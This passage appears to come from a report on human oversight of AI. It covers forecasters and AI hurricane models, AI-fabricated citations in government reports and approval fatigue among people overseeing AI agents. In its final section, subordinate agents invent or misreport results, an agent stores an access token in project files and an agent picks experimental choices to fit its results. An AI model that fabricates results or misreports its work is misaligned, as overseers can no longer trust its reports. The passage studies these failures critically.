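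When forecasters changed the statistical guidance by at least 8°F, they reduced its error by about 15 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent for small changes. This shows that they could recognise large errors in that guidance. But it was weaker than the corrected ensembles, so the result does not show whether forecasters could recognise large errors in the best guidance.

### AI models in operation

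The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that ECMWF launched an AI ensemble in July 2025 and that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, launched its own that December. NHC also worked with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, on a hurricane model and began using it during the 2025 season.

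In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer, said that AI and physics-based models make different types of error, so forecasters learn more from having both. However, the two types of model are only partly independent. Both start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, so poor observations could cause errors in both.

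The table gives average errors for 2025 from NHC's verification, with track errors in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and intensity errors in knots. The ECMWF model in the table is the physics-based one.

| Forecast | Official | DeepMind | HCCA | ECMWF | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| Atlantic track, 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
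| Atlantic track, 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 48 hours | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 72 hours | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 120 hours | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 |
| Atlantic intensity, 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
| Atlantic intensity, 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
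| Atlantic intensity, 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 48 hours | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 15.3 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 72 hours | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 120 hours | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 26.0 | 18.5 |

DeepMind's model had Atlantic track errors 16 per cent lower than NHC's at 48 hours and 18 per cent lower at 72, a gap that Cangialosi and colleagues understate when they write that the model "slightly outperformed" NHC up to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the model's track error was 22 per cent lower at 120 hours. On intensity, NHC's official forecast was about level with the model in the Atlantic and better in the eastern Pacific. NHC's own track figures for 2025 are inconsistent with Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses any individual model.

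The forecasters could see DeepMind's output and could have matched its track errors by copying it, so at 48 and 72 hours their departures from it made the forecast worse on average. They had good reasons to be cautious about the model, which was in its first season and was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The samples are small. There were only 59 Atlantic track forecasts for 120 hours, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same errors, so the official forecast's narrow lead at that range could easily be luck.

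NHC published its 2025 verification in March 2026, but only preliminary figures exist for the 2026 season. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30 per cent lower than NHC's at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Lowry reported in mid-October that the model was still ahead. Most of this evidence must come from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

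That hurricane, Isaias, showed how quickly forecasters' practice had changed. The physics-based models generally predicted a weaker storm with landfall farther west. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reported that NHC instead stayed close to DeepMind's forecast and predicted a Category 2 hurricane from its first advisory. Isaias hit Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm on 9 October. Lowry reports that DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the physics-based ensembles put landfall at least 24 hours too late.

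NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL that forecasters relied on the AI because the physics-based models were inconsistent and the AI had proved reliable. But forecasters can't always explain why it succeeds. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that he was uncomfortable not knowing why the model was right. A long record of accuracy can justify trusting a model without an explanation, but only for the kinds of storm in that record. A run of successes can also lead people to stop checking, as with the radiologists whose AI gave ten correct suggestions before its first wrong one.

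### What is left for the forecaster

A model can have the lowest average error and still do badly in the cases that matter most. Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, accounted for about a tenth of NHC's Atlantic forecasts in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, NHC predicted a larger share of these episodes than the models in its comparison. It also did better on a measure calculated like the threat score, which penalizes false alarms, so its advantage didn't come just from predicting rapid intensification more often.

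This is the best evidence that hurricane forecasters still add accuracy, but most of it predates DeepMind's model, which NHC used only in the last of the three seasons. In October 2025, forecasters predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5 when its winds were only 80 miles an hour, largely because of DeepMind's projections, according to KSL. Melissa later devastated Jamaica. NOAA describes the model's track forecasts for the storm as comparable to the official ones or slightly better.

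The evidence on extreme rain is weaker. *Extreme quantitative precipitation forecast performance at the weather prediction center* (Sukovich, Ralph and colleagues, 2014) found that forecasts of extreme rain improved faster from 2001 to 2011 than forecasts of smaller amounts, but better models could account for much of that. Novak and colleagues compared forecasters with models directly and found that the forecasters beat the GFS and ECMWF models at predicting three-inch rainfalls one day ahead in 2012, but had no significant advantage three days ahead.

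Forecasters can also protect the public from a model's failures. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based counterpart but had no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Someone who relied on its intensity forecasts because its tracks were excellent would have badly underestimated dangerous storms. NHC's forecasters avoided that mistake, but a person isn't necessarily needed once a weakness is known, because software such as HCCA can give the model less weight or correct its forecasts. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, although it doesn't yet apply to the ensembles that forecasters prefer.

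It is harder to design automated checks for kinds of failure that haven't been seen before. Novak and colleagues say that forecasters have removed faulty guidance from a consensus, such as a model run with a nonexistent tropical cyclone. They don't report how often this happened or how often forecasters removed a run that later proved right, so the overall value of these removals is unknown.

Forecasters also add consistency, which NHC measures. A forecast that swings from one city to another every six hours is hard to plan around, even if its average error is low. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecast changed less from cycle to cycle than forecasts from the leading physics-based models and consensus aids, but the comparison didn't include DeepMind.

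The evidence about DeepMind's consistency is mixed. Brennan said the AI models had been steadier than the physics-based ones during Isaias. But when Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts shifted erratically while NHC's moved steadily east. Local 10 quotes James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, as saying the official forecast seemed to settle on the right track sooner. DeepMind still had the lower average error for the storm, so average error may be of little use to an official who has to order an evacuation.

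People should also have an advantage in communication, but there is less evidence for it. NHC sizes its forecast cone to contain about two-thirds of its track errors from the past five years. The cone's width doesn't depend on whether the models agree about the current storm, so a forecaster has to say when the forecast is unusually uncertain. Hogsett argued that lives and property would be at greater risk without experts to give a coherent message. He may well be right, but he cited no comparison of how people responded to warnings with and without a human forecaster. Generative AI can also make communication worse, as when a Weather Service office published a map with invented towns.

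The decision to warn involves a value judgement that a more accurate model can't make unnecessary. In a standard simplified model, an official should act when:

p > C / L

Here p is the probability that the storm will hit, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would prevent. If an evacuation costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, the official should order it when p exceeds 10 per cent. A better forecast gives a better value of p, but people still have to set the threshold by deciding how much weight to give a death, a closed hospital or a needless night in a shelter. Satellite operators do the same for collisions. NHC's scores for track and intensity don't measure whether people apply the threshold better than software would.

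### Whether forecasters lose their skill

Leonard Snellman, a senior Weather Service scientist, warned in 1977 that forecasters were beginning to pass guidance on without analysing the weather themselves. He called this "meteorological cancer" and feared they would lose their skill. In 2003 the meteorologist Lance Bosart gave a narrower warning, summarised by Novak and colleagues, that automation may weaken forecasters' ability to recognise the critical moments when they should depart from the guidance.

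The long record doesn't show whether these warnings are right. The forecasters' shrinking advantage on temperature could mean they were losing skill, or equally that the guidance was improving faster than they were. Their growing lead over ECMWF's rain forecasts suggests that people can keep learning while they use good guidance. To tell which explanation is right, the Weather Service would need to know how well its forecasters perform without guidance, which ordinary verification doesn't measure.

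Medical researchers have come closer to measuring deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It examines only procedures done without the AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent.

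A fall that large within months is worrying, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

Learners may be at greater risk than experts. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. In a later exam without AI, students who had used an ordinary chat interface scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without access. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those without access. A new forecaster who has always had an accurate AI track on her screen may be more like these students than like the Polish doctors.

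Neither result carries over directly to forecasting. Forecasters have hours to work, compare models that often disagree, and soon see what the storm did, whereas a doctor searches a moving image for seconds at a time and may never learn what she missed. These differences should slow the loss of skill, but they would matter less if forecasters came to rely on one model that was nearly always right. Forecasters would then have few disagreements to resolve and little practice at recognising the model's mistakes.

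### Fewer edits or more practice

The scores support making fewer manual changes. If forecasters have no general advantage over the best guidance, most small edits take time without improving the forecast, and some make it worse. Novak and colleagues favour starting from the most accurate guidance and changing it only when confidence is high. They say this approach helped the forecasters improve on ECMWF's rain forecasts. It would also leave forecasters more time to explain the forecast to the people who have to act on it.

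The argument for more practice is Bainbridge's irony of automation, that a forecaster who rarely changes the guidance will be least prepared on the dangerous days when it fails. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for making fewer edits, but one bad hurricane forecast could do enough harm to outweigh many small gains in average accuracy.

An office could have each forecaster write some practice forecasts before seeing the AI guidance, keep these out of the official product and score them against the same baseline every year. If the skill of these forecasts fell over several seasons, that would be a warning of the loss Snellman feared.

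The office could also score every large departure from the best guidance and record the forecaster's reasons. A hurricane season may provide only a few such cases, so it would take years to learn whether the departures help. Rain and temperature forecasters make predictions every day across the whole country and could find out much sooner.

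## Reports and papers: when a signature is not a check

A false reference can stay in an official report until somebody tries to look it up, because nobody scores reports for accuracy as they do weather forecasts. Since 2025, journalists, outside researchers and an expert witness have found such references in documents that senior officials had approved.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

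In May 2025, a White House commission of Cabinet officials and government scientists, chaired by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of children's health known as the MAHA report. According to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, reporters contacted researchers named in the footnotes and found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. Epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, counted four nonexistent papers and three real ones that the commission had misrepresented.

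The commission had misread other real sources. It cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, told NOTUS that the review hadn't covered therapy. Mariana Figueiro said the commission had used her study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

Somebody almost certainly used AI to collect some of the MAHA report's references. The Washington Post found web addresses containing "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT, according to the Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. One marker was attached to a real article about baby formula, so the markers don't prove that ChatGPT invented the missing studies. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt referred a question about AI to the health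 department, whose spokeswoman did not say where the fabricated references had come from.

As chair, Kennedy should answer for the report, but that does not show who, if anyone, opened its sources. Stephen Lynch, then the acting senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, asked him in a letter for the title and role of everyone who had drafted the report, and for a description of how the studies had been reviewed and by whom (Lynch, 2025).

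Leavitt blamed "formatting issues", and the department said the substance of the report was unchanged. But Tuquero found that the commission had removed its claim that drugs are overprescribed in 25 to 40 per cent of mild asthma cases, and had rewritten a claim about drug advertising. The commission kept other claims and found new sources for them. For example, it had said that 20 to 25 per cent of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms, and the figure in the new source was 21 per cent. A claim with a fabricated reference may still be true, but the reference gives the reader no evidence for it.

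NOTUS counted at least 18 changed citations within about a day, and some of the corrections were also wrong. The commission replaced McKenzie's review with an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who said his research covered adults and couldn't support a claim about children. This kind of mistake is likely when a writer keeps a claim and looks for a new source to support it. The White House also stopped marking its corrections and removed its notes about earlier ones, so readers could find the changes only by comparing archived copies.

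### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff a chatbot called Elsa in June 2025. Later that month its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that the agency was very unlikely to release anything that hadn't been "reviewed by a lot of eyes", according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025). He also said that Elsa could not invent material when it worked from a document library, because the system forced it to cite documents. He later accepted that it could invent material in its general mode. A chatbot that has to cite a real document can still misdescribe it.

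In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI, had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." An FDA reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. One was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.

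The use of AI is certain here, but the evidence of errors comes from anonymous staff. None of them pointed to a published FDA document or a drug approval that contained fabricated output from Elsa. The employees who should have checked the output did notice the problem, so at least some of the checking worked, though it took them time. Several layers of review would have caught the invented guidance only if at least one reviewer had tried to find it, as these employees did.

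FDA commissioner Marty Makary told CNN that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The health department told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. It acknowledged to NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and said the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. It did not mention giving reviewers more time, though lack of time was the difficulty CNN's source had described.

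### The Weather Service's invented towns

In January 2026, the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map showed a 10 per cent chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and placed "Whata Bod" outside the worst of them. Neither place exists. *‘Whata Bod’* (Mellen, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed a local office had used AI to make the base map.

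The office should have caught this before posting, since anyone could have compared the names with an ordinary map. It deleted the post on the day the Washington Post asked about it. The agency said it had quickly corrected a map with "illegible city names", but the two invented names were legible. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* reported that the replacement also looked AI-generated, though it had fewer errors.

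The agency told Mellen that it does not prohibit AI in public material, though such use is uncommon. It promised to evaluate results carefully and to stop using AI where it isn't effective, but it did not announce a specific check. John Sokich, who had retired after 45 years at the agency, said its policy is to label experimental products and that leaving the label off was probably an oversight. A label would have warned readers but would not have corrected the towns. In November 2025, the Rapid City office had posted an image with misspelt place names and the Google Gemini logo. The agency did not confirm that AI had made the image, though the logo makes it very likely.

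### Later cases in public bodies

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources invented by AI. Researchers at a German university found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* (2026). South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after critics found that at least six of its 67 academic references were fake. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was unverified AI citations. Withdrawing the draft was a more serious response than editing it online, and Malatsi also promised consequences for the people responsible for quality assurance as well as drafting.

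In other cases nobody has established that AI was involved. A presentation on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, intended for its vaccine committee, cited a study that didn't exist. Landymore reports in *CDC Report on Vaccines and Autism Caught Citing Hallucinated Study* that it was unclear whether a person or an AI had invented the study.

In June 2026 the US health department introduced new conditions for its grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and cancelled 53 of the 66 it was funding. The dispute went to court. An expert witness examined seven articles the department had cited and could not find five of them as described, according to 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*. Two appeared to be invented, and three were real papers credited to the wrong journals.

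On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy as "likely arbitrary and capricious". Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* quotes him as calling such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that the department had used AI, and he didn't need to, because an agency must give adequate reasons for its policy however it produced them. The citations were only part of his reasoning, and he did not restore the cancelled grants.

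### How common fabricated references are

Researchers at Columbia University found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research, in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. In a second study, of science, engineering and computer science papers, they found fabricated references in one of every 435 papers in the first three months of 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* (2026) reports both results.

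ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* attributes a much higher figure to a study in Nature, which found that more than 2.5 per cent of papers from 2025 had at least one "potentially hallucinated" citation, compared with 0.3 per cent in 2024. Some of the difference may come from counting citations that are only "potentially" hallucinated. To count fabricated references, researchers check each reference against databases of real publications and decide how to treat those with no match. Some of these are fabricated, but others are misspelt titles, old books or government reports that the databases don't include. A study that counts every unmatched reference will get a higher figure than one that counts only confirmed fabrications. All three figures show an increase, but they shouldn't be used to rank fields.

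The second Columbia study covered 21.6 million citations in 500,000 papers, or about 43 per paper. If each affected paper had only one fabricated reference, a reader would have to look up about 19,000 references to find one. Affected papers often have more than one, but fabrications would still be so rare that a person checking by hand could easily miss them, as the volunteers missed rare targets in images.

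Journals mostly respond by retracting the paper. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identification numbers into formatted references. Ordinary reference software does this reliably by looking up each number. Copilot generated references that looked right, but most of the dozen or so in the commentary could not be found in public databases. The authors admitted they hadn't checked the references. They had also made a figure with AI, which the journal prohibits.

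Some researchers have faced personal consequences. The senior author of a retracted paper on fertility in Hong Kong gave up his post as an associate dean, and his university said it would put the first author, a doctoral student, through its disciplinary process. In South Korea, a researcher whose government-funded study had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references received a three-year publishing ban, the Korea JoongAng Daily reports. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced in November 2025 that it would reject papers that made extensive undisclosed use of language models. The rule covers only undisclosed use, so authors who disclosed their use of AI would need another reason to check their references.

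### What checking a document involves

Checking a document takes five steps, and software can do more of the early ones than the later ones.

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve every reference | Look up the identifier and compare title, authors, journal and year | Investigate anything with no match |
| Open the source | Retrieve it and flag dead links and retractions | Confirm that it is the right document and version |
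| Match each claim to it | Find the relevant passage and flag possible mismatches | Judge whether the passage supports the claim |
| Rerun each calculation | Repeat the arithmetic from the original data | Decide whether it was the right calculation |
| Look for omissions | Search for related work | Judge whether the missing evidence changes the conclusion |

Tuquero checked the reference to Keyes's supposed paper in three ways. A search for the title found no such article, the digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for a publication, led to an error page, and the journal issue contained a different article at that point. Software can run these checks on a whole bibliography in minutes. The Science family of journals already uses automated reference checks and had not found a fake reference in any paper it had published, according to 李 and 梅. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*,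 in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that AIP Publishing, the American Physical Society and IOP Publishing have tried AI-based citation checks.

It is important to look up every reference, not just a sample, because one invented study can discredit an entire report. The first version of the MAHA report had 522 footnotes. If seven cited nonexistent sources, an official who checked 20 at random would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing all seven. Checking 100 would still have left a chance of more than one in five.

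A reference may be real and still not support the claim. Cuijpers's overview existed, and software would have confirmed its details, but it covered the wrong age group. A language model with the full text might have flagged the mismatch, and could reasonably do the first check. Someone who knows the field then has to examine the flagged claims, every claim that the conclusion depends on, and a random sample of the rest to see what the model missed.

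People also misreport sources without any help from AI. In *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, George (2026) writes that the Washington Post found the "oaicite" marker in dozens of MAHA footnotes. In the Daily Herald's copy of the article, the Post counted at least 37 footnotes that appeared more than once and said only that "some" references had the marker. Unless George used a different version, the paper combines these two findings into one. The reference is genuine, so a reviewer would notice the discrepancy only by reading the article.

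The reviewer should take the numbers for a calculation from the source rather than the draft, as with the bracket's load sheet. The commission wrote that antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800 per cent between 1993 and 2009. NOTUS found that the cited paper reported an eightfold increase between 1995 and 2005. If that means prescriptions rose to eight times their original level, they increased by 700 per cent, so the commission may have got the percentage wrong as well as the dates.

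The last step is to look for omissions. Cuijpers told NOTUS that the commission had failed to mention that therapy and antidepressants together work better than either alone. Harold Farber, whose asthma research the commission cited, said that doctors both overprescribe and underprescribe. To catch such omissions, an agency could ask a specialist to list the most important studies and the strongest contrary findings before reading the draft. She could then compare her list with the bibliography and decide whether the conclusion still holds once the missing studies are included.

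Experts matter most on obscure topics. George describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, now an old model, fabricated about a fifth of its citations and did worse on specialised subjects. Newer models may do better, but few readers would notice that a paper was missing or invented on these subjects.

### Approval at the US Geological Survey

The US Geological Survey, the federal agency that studies earthquakes, water and minerals, checks a draft several times before publishing it. At least two qualified scientists who took no part in the work must review the draft, and the author must answer their comments. Managers then check that the author has properly addressed them. If the work contains new scientific interpretation, an approving official outside the author's science centre normally decides whether the Survey can release it. The Survey keeps the reviews and the author's replies, so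 an investigator can later see what the reviewers questioned. It also generally requires authors to release the data behind their conclusions, so other people can rerun the calculations.

These rules cover the Survey's scientific publications no matter how the authors drafted them, so AI-written text has to meet the same requirements. The approving official doesn't have to repeat the analysis, because she can read what two specialists said about it and how the author responded. Lynch was asking Kennedy for much the same record.

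However, peer reviewers usually focus on methods and reasoning, and may assume that the references are real. Before peer review begins, an agency should use software to check that the references exist and assign someone to check the main claims against their sources. Reviewers also can't detect a problem in data they never see being produced. In 2016, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at one of the Survey's laboratories in Colorado had manipulated results over many years. Scientists could have carefully reviewed papers based on those results and still approved them.

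A full review takes weeks or months, which is too long for a wind forecast. The Weather Service could instead approve a set of base maps once and let forecasters change only the weather data on top. Software could also reject any place name that isn't on an official list. Either measure would have kept Whata Bod off the map without delaying a warning.

### What disclosure can and can't do

Blau and colleagues treat disclosure and verification as separate duties. They say scientists should disclose which AI tools they used and distinguish the AI's contribution from their own. An author can do both without checking anything. If the PNAS authors had disclosed that Copilot formatted their references, the references would still have been false.

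Disclosure helps readers know which errors to look for. Someone who knows that a chatbot compiled a bibliography will look up the references, and someone who knows that AI drew a map will check the place names. Disclosure also helps investigators find other documents made with the same tool. But it can pass the work of checking to readers, who have less time and less access to the data than the agency does. Members of the public shouldn't have to check whether the towns on a wind forecast map are real.

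Disclosing the use of AI does not transfer accountability, because the agency still chose to publish the document. Journals hold authors responsible for AI-assisted text whether or not they disclose it, and Deloitte had to refund money even though it eventually named the model it had used. An agency that prints "AI may make mistakes" on a report has admitted it knew the risk, so a failure to check is harder to excuse.

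The threshold for disclosure can also be unclear. The National Academies Press discloses generative AI when it makes "a substantive contribution" to a product. An author might not consider using AI to format a bibliography substantive, but that use led to the PNAS commentary's retraction. A rule based on how much AI contributed can miss small uses that cause serious problems.

Telling readers what people checked would be more useful than telling them that the authors used AI. The Geological Survey's earthquake pages label each event "automatic" or "reviewed" so that readers know whether a seismologist has examined the computer's result. A report could similarly say: "AI drafted sections 2 and 3. Software located all 140 references. A toxicologist, named below, compared every claim in the summary with its source. Nobody searched for unpublished studies." If the note were false, an investigator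 would know whom to question and about which step.

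## AI agents: oversight when no one can approve every step

An AI agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools. It may have changed files, run programs or moved equipment long before there is a finished result to check. With a written report, a reviewer can check the finished text against its sources before anyone relies on it.

### What changes over hundreds of steps

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to work out the drag on a new wing from a week of wind tunnel data. The agent takes about 200 steps to find the files, write code to clean the readings, fit a curve and draft a summary. At step 12 it discards some readings as sensor faults, but they were real and showed the airflow beginning to separate from the wing. Every later step handles the remaining readings correctly. The engineer receives a clear explanation and a smooth curve, which looks better than it would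 have with the discarded readings.

An agent that rarely errs at any one step can still be unreliable over a whole task. If it got each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete 200 steps without a mistake only about 13 per cent of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, and many mistakes do no harm, so this figure only illustrates the risk in long tasks. Agents can also call a tool with the wrong settings or misreport what it returned, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. An engineer who reads only the final summary can't see either fault.

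Many agents ask a person for permission before they act, but the number of requests makes oversight difficult. This example assumes that an engineer has six hours a day for requests and needs six minutes to examine one properly, that 2 per cent of requests are bad, and that a proper examination catches half of the bad ones. The second column applies the earlier formula for checking time to ten times as many requests.

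| | Normal load | Ten times the load |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 60 | 600 |
| Time for each | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Bad requests | 1.2 | 12 |
| Bad requests she stops | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bad requests she approves | 0.6 | 11.2 |

With ten times as many requests, she approves nearly 19 times as many bad ones. This estimate is optimistic, because the formula gives her some chance of finding an error from the first second, and she may need half a minute to understand what a request would do. The agency could hire nine more engineers, but that might cost more than the agent saves. Since 588 of the 600 requests are harmless, she will also learn that approving without reading nearly always turns out well.

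### How people oversee agents in practice

Developers of agents call this habit "approval fatigue". In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, arguing that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They reviewed earlier research rather than studying participants themselves. They point out a conflict for the agent's user, who wants the task finished but is also supposed to interrupt it if something looks wrong.

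Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't demonstrate it in any particular agent. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, tired users who approve anything that reads smoothly will teach agents to write smooth, confident summaries, which will be even easier to approve. They recommend auditing approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system before using them in training.

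They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user results to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan that is still running. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how much people could improve with practice.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 software developers who already oversee AI agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All the developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers chose experienced users because less experienced ones would probably find oversight harder. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because developers elsewhere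 were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, worked out a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. Correcting an agent mid-task was also unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

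Developers did most of their checking afterwards, and how closely they checked depended on the code. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on how it worked. For prototypes, some developers let the agent do almost anything. Corrections added work because the agent might change something else while fixing a fault, so developers felt they had to review all the code again.

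To save time, they relied on four shortcuts:

| What developers relied on | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The agent's plan, as a guide to what it did | Steps where the agent departed from the plan |
| Passing tests | Faults the tests don't cover |
| A quick look at the output, the changes or the agent's reasons | Errors that look normal |
| Trust in the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Almost any error, because the developer may not recognise it |

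The last shortcut is the most worrying for an agency whose staff use agents outside their own field. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Although they had read every line, they said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when the agents agreed, though agreement is weak evidence if both were trained on similar material.

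Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that nobody can follow completely. They may be right, but nobody counted the errors that the shortcuts missed, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the shortcuts were good enough. The participants also gave their agents relatively small tasks. Mitchell and colleagues draw on these interviews for several of their claims about coding agents, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the two aren't independent evidence.

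### Agents with a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much longer task. They took one central question from each of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

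Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for computing. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

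David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found the experimental choices "bizarre" and thought they had been made to fit the results. The agent appeared to have hand-picked the personality traits it tested. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, called its main inference "a huge leap". The agent had tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that type could work.

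The agents had received similar criticism before. Kirgis and colleagues gave them access to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer noted the hand-picked traits and the unsupported inference, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The experts recognised which faults were fatal, but the AI reviews listed those faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The AI reviewers may not be good judges either, because both papers were poor and the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

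Requiring a person to approve each step would probably not have saved either project. Running another experiment or renting another processor was usually reasonable in itself. The damaging decision was to stop looking for a better approach, which the agents could do without permission. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before its original deadline, and never changed direction again. An expert who read the log at the end of the first day could have challenged these choices while there was still time.

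Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. One agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files, where someone who reviewed only the finished paper would not have seen it.

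Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Some members of the core team are also known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found many of the same weaknesses, although this agent did find realistic data. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

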